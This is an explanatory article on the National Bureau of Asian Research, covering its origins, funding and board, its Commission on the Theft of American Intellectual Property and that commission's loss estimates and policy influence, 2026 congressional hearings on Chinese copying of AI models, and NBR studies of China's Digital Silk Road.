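# The National Bureau of Asian Research and US-China Competition in AI

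## What the National Bureau of Asian Research is and how it works

The National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR) is a non-profit think tank with offices in Seattle and Washington, D.C. It opened in 1989 and studies Asia for people who make US policy or try to influence it, such as members of Congress and their staff, officials, military officers, and company executives. Outside specialists write much of what it publishes. Its subjects range from natural gas markets to nuclear deterrence, and it began covering AI fairly recently.

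The rivalry with China explains much of the interest in AI. The two countries have the world's leading AI developers, and Washington treats their competition as a matter of military power as well as trade. It restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers and wants other Asian countries to build on American technology. NBR's *2023 Annual Report* lists AI first among "globally disruptive forces", ahead of the energy transition and tensions between China and the West.

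### Origins

The idea for NBR came from Henry M. Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State and one of the firmest opponents of the Soviet Union in Congress. Kenneth Pyle, who ran the University of Washington's School of International Studies, tells the story in NBR's commemorative booklet *Our First Fifteen Years* (2004). Pyle went to Jackson in 1978 for help with fundraising and later travelled around Asia with him. Jackson thought the government knew far too little about the region, partly because of the damage McCarthyism had done. He wanted a "National Sino-Soviet Center" because he believed relations between the two communist powers were key to the outcome of the Cold War. He died in 1983, before he and Pyle had settled what form the centre would take.

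In 1986 Jackson's friends in Congress secured $10 million in the defence budget to endow a foundation in his name. The foundation paid for a feasibility study and then, together with Boeing, for the start of the institution. The National Bureau of Asian and Soviet Research opened beside the University of Washington on 17 May 1989, with Pyle as founding president. The Soviet Union collapsed two years later, and in 1992 the organisation dropped "and Soviet" from its name. NBR calls itself independent, and it is in the sense that no agency or party runs it, but its first money came from a foundation that Congress had endowed and from Boeing, a large defence contractor.

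Richard Ellings, the first executive director, visited 17 research institutions before the founders chose a design. They borrowed most from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which sponsors the work of economists who stay at their universities. The booklet called hiring all of the country's Asia experts "an expensive act of futility", so NBR would commission work from them instead and keep its own staff small. The founders called this an "institute without walls". They departed from the economists' model in one way, by having NBR reach policymakers directly, through briefings and help with congressional hearings, and sometimes compete for government contracts.

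In its first decade NBR used these methods to support closer trade with China. Congress then voted every year on whether to renew China's normal trade status, and NBR says it took up the question because China scholars of both parties almost unanimously wanted renewal. It brought panels of these scholars before Congress in 1997 and 1999. NBR's later work, beginning with its commission on intellectual property theft, is much tougher on Beijing. Opinion among American China experts and officials also hardened over those years, and NBR could be expected to follow because it exists to bring expert opinion to officials.

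### Leadership and board

Ellings later became president and held the post until July 2019, when Roy Kamphausen succeeded him (NBR 2019). The current president is Michael Wills, who was Kamphausen's executive vice president for many years. The notes to NBR's *Asia Insight* podcast list Wills as president from 2025 onwards, including in the first episode of 2026. He studied Chinese at Oxford and worked in London for Control Risks, a political and security risk consultancy, according to *Michael Wills*, a profile from CCI France Japon, the French chamber of commerce in Japan. Before becoming president, he ran NBR's finances and a series of briefings for companies on geopolitical risk.

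Many of the board's members come from business. John Rindlaub, the chairman, used to head Asian operations for the bank Wells Fargo. The directors listed in NBR's tax filing for 2023 include Tom Robertson, a deputy general counsel at Microsoft; Kurt Glaubitz, who managed corporate affairs in Asia for the oil company Chevron; Jonathan Roberts, a venture capitalist; and Long Nguyen, who heads the information-technology company Pragmatics. Joseph Tofalo, an executive at the warship builder Huntington Ingalls, served until the end of that year. The board also includes retired military officers and scholars such as Pyle.

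Microsoft's presence on the board matters most for work on AI. The company sells cloud services and AI models across Asia, so it stands to gain or lose depending on which country's technology Asian governments adopt and how they regulate it. NBR commissions papers on both questions. Microsoft's seat is a reason to look at how NBR separates its sponsors from its authors, though it is not evidence that the company shapes those papers.

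### Money and safeguards

NBR is small. It reported revenue of $4.40 million and expenses of $5.50 million for 2023, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *National Bureau Of Asian Research*. About three-quarters of the revenue came from contributions and a quarter from "program services", the heading under which American charities report fees and contracts. Revenue from program services is volatile but grew from $65,000 in 2012 to $1.1 million in 2023. An automatically generated summary in *The National Bureau of Asian Research*, from the charity-data firm Impala, gives total revenue of $4.8 million for 2024.

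NBR spent more than it took in during ten of the thirteen years from 2011 to 2023, and its net assets fell from $8.1 million to minus $1.5 million. A single year's result can mislead, because a charity may book a multi-year grant all at once and then spend it slowly, but thirteen years is long enough for that to even out. Impala puts the 2024 operating budget at about $4.1 million, well under that year's revenue, so the deficits may have stopped. Even so, an organisation with no reserves depends more on its next sponsor than one with an endowment does.

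The identities of NBR's sponsors are only partly public. NBR's *Company Profile*, a notice for job applicants, lists its funding sources by type: its own funds, foundations, corporations, the US government and individuals. Government grants supplied more than 5% of revenue in 2024, by Impala's count, and no single funder supplied half. Foundation grants are easier to trace because American foundations must report them. Grantable's *The National Bureau of Asian Research*, which compiles those reports, lists $1.2 million from six grantmakers between 2020 and 2024. NBR received about $14.2 million in contributions from 2020 to 2023 alone. The compilation probably misses some grants, but even with a generous allowance for those, an outsider could not use it to identify who gave most of the money.

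The largest donor in that record is the Long and Kimmy Nguyen Family, with five grants worth $677,000. A Long Nguyen has sat on NBR's board since 2019. Directors of American non-profits often donate, and boards often recruit them for that reason. Other grants pay for specific work. Carnegie Corporation's *National Bureau of Asian Research* describes support for Chinese-language fellowships for American doctoral students and for research on China's strategic advances in Africa.

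NBR also offers donors access to "senior Asia policy leaders and decision-makers" through its donor societies, according to its *Annual Report 2021*. Members of one society, the Chairman's Council, heard that year from former secretary of state Madeleine Albright and from Joseph Wu, then Taiwan's foreign minister. NBR set up the council around 2004, led by executives from General Electric and ExxonMobil, to bring in business perspectives.

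NBR has a few safeguards, which concern its research more than its funding. It tells applicants that it does a small amount of contract work for companies and public bodies, always keeps the right to publish the findings, and takes on no classified or proprietary research. NBR's *Mission and History* adds that findings come from independent scholarship and "do not reflect institutional perspectives". The right to publish is the most useful of these safeguards because it stops a client from suppressing an unwelcome result, though it doesn't affect which questions get sponsored.

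The record on financial conflicts is thinner. ProPublica shows that NBR reported transactions with interested parties in every filing from 2017 to 2023. These include loans, grants and business dealings with officers, key employees, their families or firms they control, and they can be proper. Charity Navigator's *National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR)*, a rating page for donors, gives NBR zero on four of seven accountability measures, including those for having a committee to oversee audits and having no loans to or from officers. These are marks against how NBR is run, but they have no direct bearing on whether a given study is sound.

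### How a report comes about

A typical NBR project starts with a question that someone outside the organization wants answered, part of what NBR calls "critical issues identified by stakeholders". In one early case, Joachim Kempin, a senior vice president at Microsoft, recalled in NBR's booklet that he saw a television report on a women's rights conference in China and wondered why nobody held one there on intellectual property. "NBR made it happen," he wrote. In early 1996 NBR commissioned two professors, Michel Oksenberg of Stanford and Pitman Potter of the University of British Columbia, to find out why China was failing to protect copyrights and patents. An NBR adviser surveyed American industry for them. The study came out that November, and a programme of conferences in China followed. NBR's tax filings from years later list Kempin as an honorary director.

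A company whose software was widely pirated helped set the topic, and two established scholars did the writing. This arrangement gives NBR expertise it could never afford to employ, and the scholars would risk their reputations if they wrote to order. Its weakness is that whoever chooses the question and the author strongly influences the conclusion, even without editing the text.

NBR's current project on AI governance in the Indo-Pacific works the same way. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, published a paper in September 2025 on how Southeast Asian countries govern AI. In November, Nigel Cory, a nonresident fellow at NBR, published one on cooperation between those countries and the United States. Doug Strub, NBR's senior director of research and programmes, then interviewed both on a podcast. Cory is also a director at Crowell Global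 Advisors, a consultancy. Several of NBR's regular contributors have similar jobs. When NBR examined South Korea's antitrust cases against American firms, Strub's two guests were Cory and Tami Overby, a government relations partner at DGA Group, another consultancy. NBR gives these affiliations in its notes but does not list the consultancies' clients, who may have an interest in the subject.

NBR takes no institutional position, so it makes more sense to credit an argument to its author than to NBR. Two NBR papers can contradict each other, and a recommendation in one commits only its author.

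NBR publishes its work in several formats, three of which matter here. NBR Special Reports are numbered research reports, usually by outside experts and often with several chapters on one theme. *Strategic Asia* is a series of edited books on strategy in the region, published since 2001. Its contributors used to meet each winter to discuss the year's developments, then write through the spring and early summer with help from NBR's researchers. The Department of Energy was among the series' first funders. Recent volumes listed in the Carnegie Endowment's *Michael Wills* cover US-China competition and shifts in the global trading system. *Asia Policy*, a quarterly journal published since 2006, is the only one of the three with formal peer review. It also publishes roundtables, which are sets of short essays by several authors on one theme.

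NBR holds briefings after it publishes its research, and it built ties with Congress early for this purpose. It recruited 32 senators and representatives to its board of advisers in 1990, and by 2004 about a third of the Senate and fifty members of the House belonged. Membership requires very little of a politician, so these numbers are better evidence of access than of influence.

### Courses, delegations and dialogues

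NBR also convenes specialists, and its longest-running effort of this kind that bears on AI concerns the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It holds an annual PLA conference, and its PLA work has produced volumes of research. NBR and the US Army War College jointly produced one of them, on how the PLA recruits and trains its people. Brookings' *The “People” in the PLA* describes an event where the volume's authors presented it.

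NBR also runs a three-day course on the PLA in Washington for analysts and officials. The fourth, on 2–4 November 2022, included seminars, lunch discussions and a simulation exercise. Its sessions covered technological modernisation, military doctrine and recruitment, according to NBR's *The People's Liberation Army (PLA)* (2022). The fifth ran on 12–14 April 2023. Its announcement, NBR's *The People's Liberation Army (PLA)* (2023), states that the PLA "now rivals or surpasses" the US military in several areas, including the military use of AI. That is a large claim, and because it comes from a course description, it deserves less weight than a finding in a research paper. Kamphausen, then NBR's president, spoke of expanding both the PLA research and the courses when NBR announced that Cynthia Watson, a scholar who had worked with him on the conference, was joining its board.

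NBR's meetings on technology itself are more modest. On the afternoon of 18 November 2025, it held a public event in Seattle about US-Japan cooperation in AI and quantum technology. NBR's *U.S.-Japan Technology Cooperation* lists opening remarks from Wills and Japan's consul-general, Makoto Iyori, followed by a panel of just under an hour. The panellists were Kyoko Yoshinaga, who works on AI law at Keio University; Ulrike Schaede, an expert on Japanese business at the University of California San Diego and an adviser to NBR; and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. ITIF's *U.S.-Japan Technology Cooperation* (2025) confirms that the event took place. Such an event can spread ideas among people who already care about the subject, but it is not a negotiation or preparation for one.

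A more senior delegation visited Taiwan from 28 April to 2 May 2025, led by John Aquilino, a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific. NBR followed the trip with a podcast on Taiwan's strategic outlook, but doesn't mention AI or the chip industry in its description of the visit. The exchange on AI with Southeast Asia has consisted of the commissioned papers and the podcast discussion.

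None of these meetings is quite a Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials from different countries meet unofficially and can float ideas that their governments could not, then report back. NBR does have experience with something close to one. The conferences that grew out of the 1996 study brought American specialists together with Chinese officials, judges and lawyers in Chongqing, Shanghai and Beijing. A few days before the Shanghai meeting in 1999, an American plane bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and official cooperation between the two countries stopped. The Chinese hosts, led by Wang Daohan, a mentor of President Jiang Zemin, went ahead anyway. The participants discussed intellectual property for three days while demonstrators threw rocks at the US embassy.

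NBR has no known dialogue of this kind with China on AI. The Brookings Institution and the National Committee on US-China Relations hold the established Track II talks on that subject, Brookings with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

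## The commission on intellectual property theft and NBR's effect on US policy

NBR's best claim to have changed US policy is the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property (the IP Commission). NBR set it up in 2012 to address the copying of American inventions, software and trade secrets in China, which NBR had also studied in 1996. Former officials and executives replaced the professors who had worked on the earlier study. The commission produced an estimate of the cost of this theft that politicians still quote, and 21 policy proposals whose outcomes are fairly easy to trace.

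The commission's co-chairs were Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, and Jon Huntsman, a former governor of Utah and ambassador to China. The other members were Craig Barrett, who had run Intel; Slade Gorton, a former senator from Washington State; William Lynn, a former deputy secretary of defence who ran the defence contractor DRS Technologies; Deborah Wince-Smith of the Council on Competitiveness, a group of business, university and labour leaders; and Michael Young, president of the University of Washington. Richard Ellings and Roy Kamphausen of NBR directed the staff. NBR and its policy centre, which is named after Gorton, paid for the work.

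After eleven months of meetings, the IP Commission (2013) concluded that "hectoring governments and prosecuting individuals" had failed. It wanted to make theft unprofitable by threatening foreign firms' access to the American market. Business leaders gave it information anonymously, which let them speak without fear of retaliation from Beijing but means that nobody outside the commission can check what they said.

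### The $300 billion estimate

In its 2013 report, the commission put the annual cost of intellectual property (IP) theft at "over $300 billion". It started from a 2010 remark by Keith Alexander, then head of the National Security Agency, rather than adding up losses. Alexander said that American IP was worth about $5 trillion and that thieves took roughly $300 billion of it over computer networks each year. The commission reasoned that hacking was only part of the problem, since thieves also bribe employees, copy hard drives and sell pirated goods. It concluded that total losses were in the hundreds of billions and, to give a sense of size, said they were at least in the range of US exports to Asia, which were $320 billion in 2012.

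The number was also older than Alexander's remark. A footnote in the report cites a 2002 US counterintelligence document that mentions private estimates of up to $300 billion a year for economic espionage by all methods. The figure barely changed over a decade in which hacking spread and China's economy grew several times larger, so it seems to have been repeated by convention rather than measured again.

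The most careful study the IP Commission cited gave a figure well below $300 billion. The US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, estimated that Chinese infringement cost American firms $48.2 billion in 2009, within a range of $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion. The IP Commission attributed 50% to 80% of the problem to China. Dividing the top of the agency's range by the lowest of those shares gives a worldwide total of only about $181 billion. The IP Commission replied that the agency had probably missed much trade-secret theft, which victims often hide or never discover, and that many vulnerable companies had not taken part. Those gaps are a good reason to think the true figure is higher than the agency's, but they don't show that it is $300 billion.

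The commission called the exact figure "unknowable" and admitted to drawing some conclusions from incomplete data. It also noted in an appendix that government auditors could not find underlying studies for three widely cited estimates attributed to federal agencies.

### The range of $225 billion to $600 billion

In its update, the IP Commission (2017) did add up losses, in three categories.

| Category | Low estimate | High estimate | Main assumption |
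|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | $41 billion | One in five fakes, by value, replaces a genuine sale |
| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion | Losses equal 0.1% of US GDP |
| Trade secrets | $180 billion | $540 billion | Losses equal 1% to 3% of US GDP |
| Total | $227 billion | $599 billion | |

The estimate for counterfeit goods took the most steps to calculate. A study by the OECD and the EU's intellectual property office used customs seizures to estimate that fakes made up as much as 2.5% of world trade and about 5% of EU imports. The commission applied both rates to American imports and got $58 billion to $118 billion for 2015, though 5% of the import total it cites is nearer $114 billion. It then added $85 billion for fake American goods sold around the world, which probably involves some double counting because some of those goods were sold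 in the United States. Finally, it assumed that 20% of these sales displaced genuine ones, but conceded that nobody could know the true share.

For software, the commission started from an industry estimate that people used $52 billion worth of pirated programs worldwide in 2015. It assumed that American companies' losses equaled 0.1% of US GDP, which is about a third of that amount.

All of this hardly affects the total, because trade secrets make up 79% of the low estimate and 90% of the high one. The trade-secret figures come from a single 2014 study by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and the non-profit Center for Responsible Enterprise and Trade. The study used several proxy measures to suggest that trade-secret theft costs between 1% and 3% of GDP, and the commission multiplied those percentages by an $18 trillion economy. That range accounts for almost all of the difference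 between the commission's low estimate of $225 billion and its high estimate of $600 billion.

The commission left out patent infringement, because it lacked reliable data, and indirect harm such as weaker incentives to invent, so the true cost could exceed its range. The commission also cited an intelligence official's estimate that hacking alone cost $400 billion a year, and said it had found no evidence against that figure. But almost any large number would fit a range this wide, so the agreement is weak support.

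### The critics

The most damaging criticism comes from Mark Cohen, a former adviser to the commission. He was the US patent office's first attaché in Beijing and has worked on Chinese IP for forty years. In *Practical Proposals to Address Intellectual Property Misappropriation from China*, Cohen (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had resigned as an adviser because he thought the data was overstated. He also thought many of the complaints had nothing to do with IP. He had attacked the $600 billion figure as an "echo chamber" in a 2019 blog post. China IPR's *Upcoming Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026) links to that post as a statement of his position.

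Cohen accepts that theft happens. His larger objection is that the word "theft" leads Washington to demand more criminal prosecutions in China, which strengthen the Chinese state. By his count, China now brings about 19,000 criminal IP cases a year, against fewer than fifty federal cases in a typical year in the United States. He would rather American companies used China's civil courts, where incomplete data suggest that foreigners often do well. This part of his criticism only partly applies to the commission, which asked for more money for the FBI but also wanted to give American companies a new right to sue in US courts.

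Cohen spoke to the commission about civil remedies, and NBR asked him to write up his argument and published the article in July 2021, according to China IPR's *Rethinking US IP Diplomacy* (2021). Another critic, Techdirt, complained in *Fear Mongering Report Suggests 'IP Theft From China' One Of The Biggest*, a week after the 2013 report appeared, that a private think tank had given its project an official-sounding name. The complaint is fair, since "commission" suggests a public body, but it has no bearing on the estimate.

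At the hearing where Cohen testified, Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group to counter economic espionage, called $600 billion "woefully underreporting" (Coalition for Prosperous America, *On Capitol Hill, China Themes Increasingly Center on Trade Theft, Espionage, IP*). He scaled up a German estimate of about $300 billion to get $1.5 trillion for the United States. His calculation has the same weakness as the commission's, because it applies a rate from one place to a different economy. His explanation of why the data are so poor is more useful. Lyons (2026) points out that American accounting rules require companies to disclose a loss only if it is probable and they can estimate it, and the future value of a stolen design in a rival's hands rarely qualifies. So the absence of reported losses doesn't show that losses are small. "Hundreds of billions" may well be right,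 but it is an informed guess, and it can't show whether a policy is working because the method could not detect an improvement.

### From proposals to laws

In its 2017 update, the commission counted five of its 21 proposals from 2013 as adopted and sixteen as pending, thirteen of them listed simply as "not implemented". Even five is generous, since one of them was counted partly because an IP attaché had been posted to Beijing, a job that Cohen held from 2004 to 2008, years before the proposal.

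Think tanks like to claim credit for laws, but the evidence for these claims varies in strength. If a bill's drafters say they took an idea from the commission, that is strong evidence of influence. If an official quotes the commission's figures, its work has reached the government but may not have changed any decision. A law's resemblance to a commission proposal is weaker evidence still, because many others may have wanted the same thing.

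| Proposal in 2013 | What followed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off foreign firms that profit from stolen IP from American banks | Sanctions power over cyber theft, 2014; executive order, 2015; mandatory sanctions, 2022 | Commission claims credit; timing fits |
| Let victims of trade-secret theft sue in federal court | Defend Trade Secrets Act, 2016 | Commission claims credit; close match |
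| Consider a foreign buyer's record on IP when screening investments | Wider screening from 2018, but the commission still wanted this test in 2021 | Resemblance |
| Impound suspect imports quickly | Commission repeated the request in 2021 | None |
| Make the national security adviser responsible for coordinating IP policy | Commission repeated the request in 2021 | None |
| Offer many more green cards to foreign science graduates | Nothing by 2017 | None |

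The commission calls the first of these laws, section 1637 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2015, its "major impact". The section allows the president to block the property of foreigners who knowingly engage in economic espionage in cyberspace. It closely follows a bill that Senator Carl Levin introduced in May 2013, the month the commission reported. The first version had no sanctions, but Levin added them when he reintroduced the bill a year later. The new bill stalled in the Senate Banking Committee, and Congress put similar language into the defence act in December 2014.

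The sanctions entered the bill after the commission had called for financial penalties, which fits the commission's account. But the update includes no statement from Levin or his co-sponsor, John McCain, that they got the idea from the commission. Presidents had also used emergency powers to impose sanctions since the 1970s, so a senator who wanted to punish hackers would not have needed a think tank to suggest sanctions. The commission probably helped, but the evidence does not show that the law depended on it.

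The law had little effect at first. President Obama signed an executive order in April 2015 that put the sanctions into effect, but by December 2016 he had not used it against anyone for stealing IP, though he used an amended version that month over Russian interference in the US election. The IP Commission (2019) cites a finding by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, that no president had ever used the power in Section 1637. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which President Biden signed in 2023, was meant to remove the president's discretion over whether to impose sanctions. It requires the administration to name foreigners who knowingly steal American trade secrets or use stolen ones, and to sanction them. The IP Commission (2023) welcomed the act as the achievement of a longstanding recommendation, which had taken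 almost ten years.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act matches the commission's recommendations most closely. Victims of trade secret theft had previously relied on differing state laws, as the Department of Commerce's *Protecting America's Secret Sauce* (2016) explains, and the new law let them sue in federal court. The commission had asked for this change, but companies with trade secrets also had good reason to ask for it, so the wording of the law doesn't show who persuaded Congress.

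### The tariffs on China

The case that the commission influenced policy is much weaker for the biggest change in trade policy of the period. On 22 March 2018 the US Trade Representative published the findings of an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, accusing China of forcing companies to hand over technology and of stealing it through hacking. Tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods followed between July and September, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Releases Updated Section 301 Report* (2018). The commission advised the administration in its *Recommendations Regarding the Trump Administration's Section 301 Investigation* (2018), dated the same month as the findings, and commented on the tariffs in May.

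The findings resemble what the commission had argued since 2013. But the commission's first report used the Trade Representative's years of complaints about Chinese practices as evidence, so ideas had passed from the government to the commission well before any passed back. The commission had also proposed punishing particular firms rather than imposing broad tariffs. Three years later, the IP Commission (2021) was still asking for measures against individual companies, such as shutting repeat offenders out of the American banking system.

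There is better evidence that officials read its work. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission quoted the IP Commission's findings on the scale of the theft in its 2018 annual report to Congress. Gorton testified before the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which monitors human rights and the rule of law there, and was introduced as a member of the IP Commission.

People who had recently held office got this kind of access easily. Blair held a chair in national security studies at NBR before he became director of national intelligence in 2009, and he returned to lead the commission after leaving that job. By March 2018 Barrett had replaced Huntsman, who was then ambassador to Russia, as co-chair. Charles Boustany, a six-term congressman from Louisiana, had joined the commission by 2019 and was also a counsellor to NBR.

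Boustany took the argument further that year in *Partial Disengagement*, an NBR report he wrote with Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg. The commission had mostly wanted to punish theft, but the report argued for limiting technology ties with China more generally. Later US restrictions on chip sales are in line with that argument, but the similarity doesn't show that the report influenced them.

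The commission had mixed views on such limits. Its 2019 review praised new export controls, government rules that restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, as an enormous step forward. But the commission also wrote in the review that export controls "are not effective in preventing the loss of IP", and that the Soviet Union evaded them even at the height of the Cold War. Its call for more green cards also supports the case for openness, because foreign graduates who stay use their knowledge in American companies, while those who are turned away take it to competitors. Cohen argues for "smart" scientific collaboration with China, on terms that protect American partners.

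### The 2026 hearings on copying AI

Congress took up Chinese IP theft again in April 2026, with AI now a large part of the subject. Lyons described a familiar kind of case, that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer convicted of stealing more than two thousand pages of trade secrets, including designs for the company's AI chips. A newer complaint concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more advanced one. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models (Toner 2026).

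NBR's figures did come up at that Senate hearing, on 22 April. Lyons attributed the $600 billion to the IP Commission by name. IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing on Chinese IP* (2026) reports that Senator Thom Tillis, who chaired the session, opened with a range of $400 billion to $600 billion a year. Medill News Service's story on the hearing gave the commission's full range, by then nine years old, but credited it to the FBI and described it as the cost of Chinese theft alone, although the commission had counted theft from all sources.

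None of these figures estimates the losses from copying AI models. The 2017 range uses data from 2015 and earlier, and distillation doesn't fit easily into its three categories because a company can distill a model by opening accounts and asking it questions, without taking any code. The figures were less prominent in discussions that were mainly about AI. Rosen (2026), in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, describes a House hearing on 16 April about Chinese efforts to steal America's lead in AI, and mentions neither NBR nor its estimates. In June, David Shedd gave the same House committee a statement on Chinese industrial espionage that also mentions neither (Shedd 2026).

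At the April hearing, Kyle Chan of Brookings treated distillation as a serious issue but argued that it could not fully explain China's progress, because Chinese laboratories were also producing real innovations (Chan 2026). To estimate how much distillation has cost American companies, lawmakers would have to separate its contribution to that progress from the contribution of the laboratories' own research, and the commission's method provides no way to do this.

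## Studies of China's digital strategy and the Digital Silk Road

While the IP Commission examined how China acquired foreign technology, other NBR authors have examined how Beijing intends to use its own, especially the cables, phone networks, data centres and platforms that Chinese companies build abroad. In 2015 Chinese planners added a digital part to the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi Jinping's programme of infrastructure projects in other countries. It has been called the Digital Silk Road since 2017. NBR's authors mostly see it as part of a deliberate effort to reshape the international order, but some researchers who have studied the Chinese planning documents doubt that it follows much of a plan.

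### Rolland on the order Beijing wants

Nadège Rolland, NBR's distinguished fellow for China studies, worked on Chinese and Asian strategy for the French Ministry of Defence from 1994 to 2014, according to a biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

Rolland (2020), in *China's Vision for a New World Order*, studies China's aims through the writings of Chinese officials and scholars and private conversations with Chinese experts, whereas most studies infer those aims from China's behaviour abroad. The party has asked scholars to develop a theory for a new order, so she treats their debates as clues to where official thinking is going. She cites scholars who reportedly have ties to the leadership, who hold senior posts or publish in well-regarded journals, or who have grants from the National Social Science Fund, since the state is unlikely to fund ideas it doesn't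 take seriously.

Rolland acknowledges that this method can establish little. Foreigners cannot see the party's internal documents or question its leaders, many scholars repeat the official line, and it is hard to tell whose views carry weight. She quotes the sinologist Simon Leys, who compared the work to "interpreting nonexistent inscriptions in invisible ink on a blank page". The grants are also weaker evidence than she suggests. They show that officials approve of a line of research, but scholars who want funding have an incentive to write what officials like to hear, whether or not anyone acts on it.

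In *A World Order Modeled by China*, her testimony to the same US-China commission, Rolland (2020) writes that Chinese leaders are confident of their country's material strength but think it lacks "discourse power", the ability to set the ideas and norms that others accept. In her view, they object to the existing order mainly because they think it gives the West more influence than its declining power deserves and because its liberal values threaten the party's hold on China.

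Chinese writers are much clearer about these grievances than about what they would build instead. Rolland infers from their fragmentary accounts that Beijing wants a "partial, loose, and malleable hegemony" over much of the developing world. China would expect deference from member countries, whether democracies or dictatorships, but would not govern them or require them to copy its system. Her testimony presents this as the modern version of imperial China's tribute system. In Rolland (2020), *An Emerging China-Centric Order*, a volume of case studies she edited that August, she calls it only "vaguely reminiscent" of that system, which fits the limited evidence better.

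The Belt and Road is an important instrument in this account, because loans, trade and infrastructure tie developing countries to China. The testimony mentions digital networks only once, when Rolland argues that the United States and its allies might have prepared for Chinese-built 5G networks if they had studied the early signs of China's ambitions.

NBR's journal *Asia Policy* has dealt with the Digital Silk Road more directly. Hemmings (2020), in *Reconstructing Order*, described it as a way to export China's technology companies and standards and its models of development and government. Carrozza (2025), in *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, worked from Chinese-language texts, as Rolland does. She found that official writing presents the initiative as a way both to connect countries and to promote "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the internet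 within its borders.

Rolland's more recent project studies "strategic space", Chinese strategists' term for the area beyond China's borders and territorial claims that they think the country needs for its rise. The idea came from a March 2021 congressional hearing on the Indo-Pacific, when she noticed that Beijing calls the region China's "periphery". *Mapping China's Strategic Space* (Rolland, 2024) traces the concept through forty years of military and academic writing. By about 2013 the concept covered almost the whole world, and later writers added economic and ideological territory to physical territory. In a short companion brief, Rolland (2024) calls military conquest on such a scale unrealistic and expects Beijing to prefer other tools, including economic and ideological ones.

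Rolland compares strategic space with the "grand area" that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, mapped out for the State Department during the Second World War. That exercise also began with defence. The planners first calculated which markets and raw materials the United States had to keep out of German hands, and they ended with a nearly global sphere of interest. Such planning is therefore not unique to China, but the Americans worked in organised study groups and sent their reports to the government. Rolland found no single Chinese task force. She writes that the Chinese participants "advance like a school of fish", separately but in much the same direction, and she cannot tell whether ideas pass from the party to the scholars or the other way.

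Chatham House (2025) reaches a similar view of Beijing's aims using a different method. Its chapter on Chinese influence counts keywords in the *People's Daily* and finds that perceptions of American hostility have risen sharply since 2018. It also interprets a 2023 Chinese white paper as proposing an alternative to the US-led order. These findings give Rolland some support, though both accounts rely largely on texts that Beijing chose to publish.

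### The argument of *China's Digital Ambitions*

*China's Digital Ambitions* (de La Bruyère, Strub and Marek), published in March 2022 as Special Report 97, is NBR's fullest study of China's digital strategy. The US State Department and the Institute for War and Peace Reporting funded it. Emily de La Bruyère, who wrote the introduction and the chapter on standards, co-founded Horizon Advisory, a consultancy that studies China's competitive strategy. The funders and the lead author all had reasons to think the subject important, so it is worth checking how much of the argument comes from Chinese sources.

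The argument starts from Chinese officials' view of data as a "factor of production", an input to the economy like land, labour or capital. De La Bruyère quotes a 2020 article in the party journal *Qiushi* that describes data this way. In this theory, a new factor of production brings an industrial revolution, which gives rising countries a chance against the leading country, whose advantages lie in the older inputs. She has good Chinese sources for this too. Chen Wenhui, vice chair of the national social security fund, wrote in 2020 that "the world landscape is facing a reshuffle" and that China had a first-mover advantage.

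De La Bruyère's crucial next step is to argue that the greatest power comes from controlling how data moves rather than from owning it. Her example is Amazon, which can see what sells and copy it, but gains more from deciding which products shoppers see. Similarly, a state that ran the software of the world's ports could direct shipments of cobalt without sending troops to Congolese mines. In the introduction, she supports this argument with her own earlier article in *Asia Policy* and a magazine piece about Amazon, but quotes no Chinese planner. The officials she quotes elsewhere say that data will make countries rich and powerful, and she infers from this that Beijing wants to control the world's data flows.

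If de La Bruyère is right, China needs physical networks, the platforms that run on them, the technical standards they follow, and the rules that governments apply. With these it could spread propaganda, decide which companies succeed, and watch an adversary's movements and cut that adversary's communications. She thinks that China's size, centralised government and industrial capacity give it an edge in this contest, and that innovation may matter less than it used to.

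Samantha Hoffman's chapter on infrastructure draws its evidence from Chinese law and a list of contracts. The National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work and keep it secret. The Data Security Law covers activity outside China that could harm Chinese state security. Huawei agreed in 2017 to supply Serbia's interior ministry with cameras, facial recognition and a data centre. It has also provided equipment for a data centre in Cameroon, with help from the Export-Import Bank of China.

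Most of this evidence shows what Beijing could obtain rather than what it has obtained. Hoffman says this is true of Hisense, a partly state-owned maker of smart televisions whose privacy policy lets it keep customers' data in China. Her strongest case is GTCOM, a translation company controlled by the party's propaganda department. GTCOM says it collects two to three petabytes of data a year around the world and that its work contributes to state security.

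Karen Sutter shows how Chinese platform companies grow large in a home market that restricts foreign rivals and then expand abroad. In March 2020 President Trump blocked the hotel-software company Shiji from acquiring StayNTouch. Shiji began selling directly to American hotels instead, and says that more than 56% of them now use its technology. The case is good evidence that screening investments one at a time can miss the larger pattern. But Sutter chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, and she notes that several of the platforms are at an early stage, so the cases can't be used to judge how common or successful such efforts are.

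Nigel Cory's chapter covers China's efforts to spread its approach to digital regulation, and Greg Levesque's covers security. Levesque's example of Beijing exploiting another country's dependence is China's restriction of rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over islands. This was coercion, but it involved minerals that China could stop shipping, so the example is little evidence of whether control of data would work the same way.

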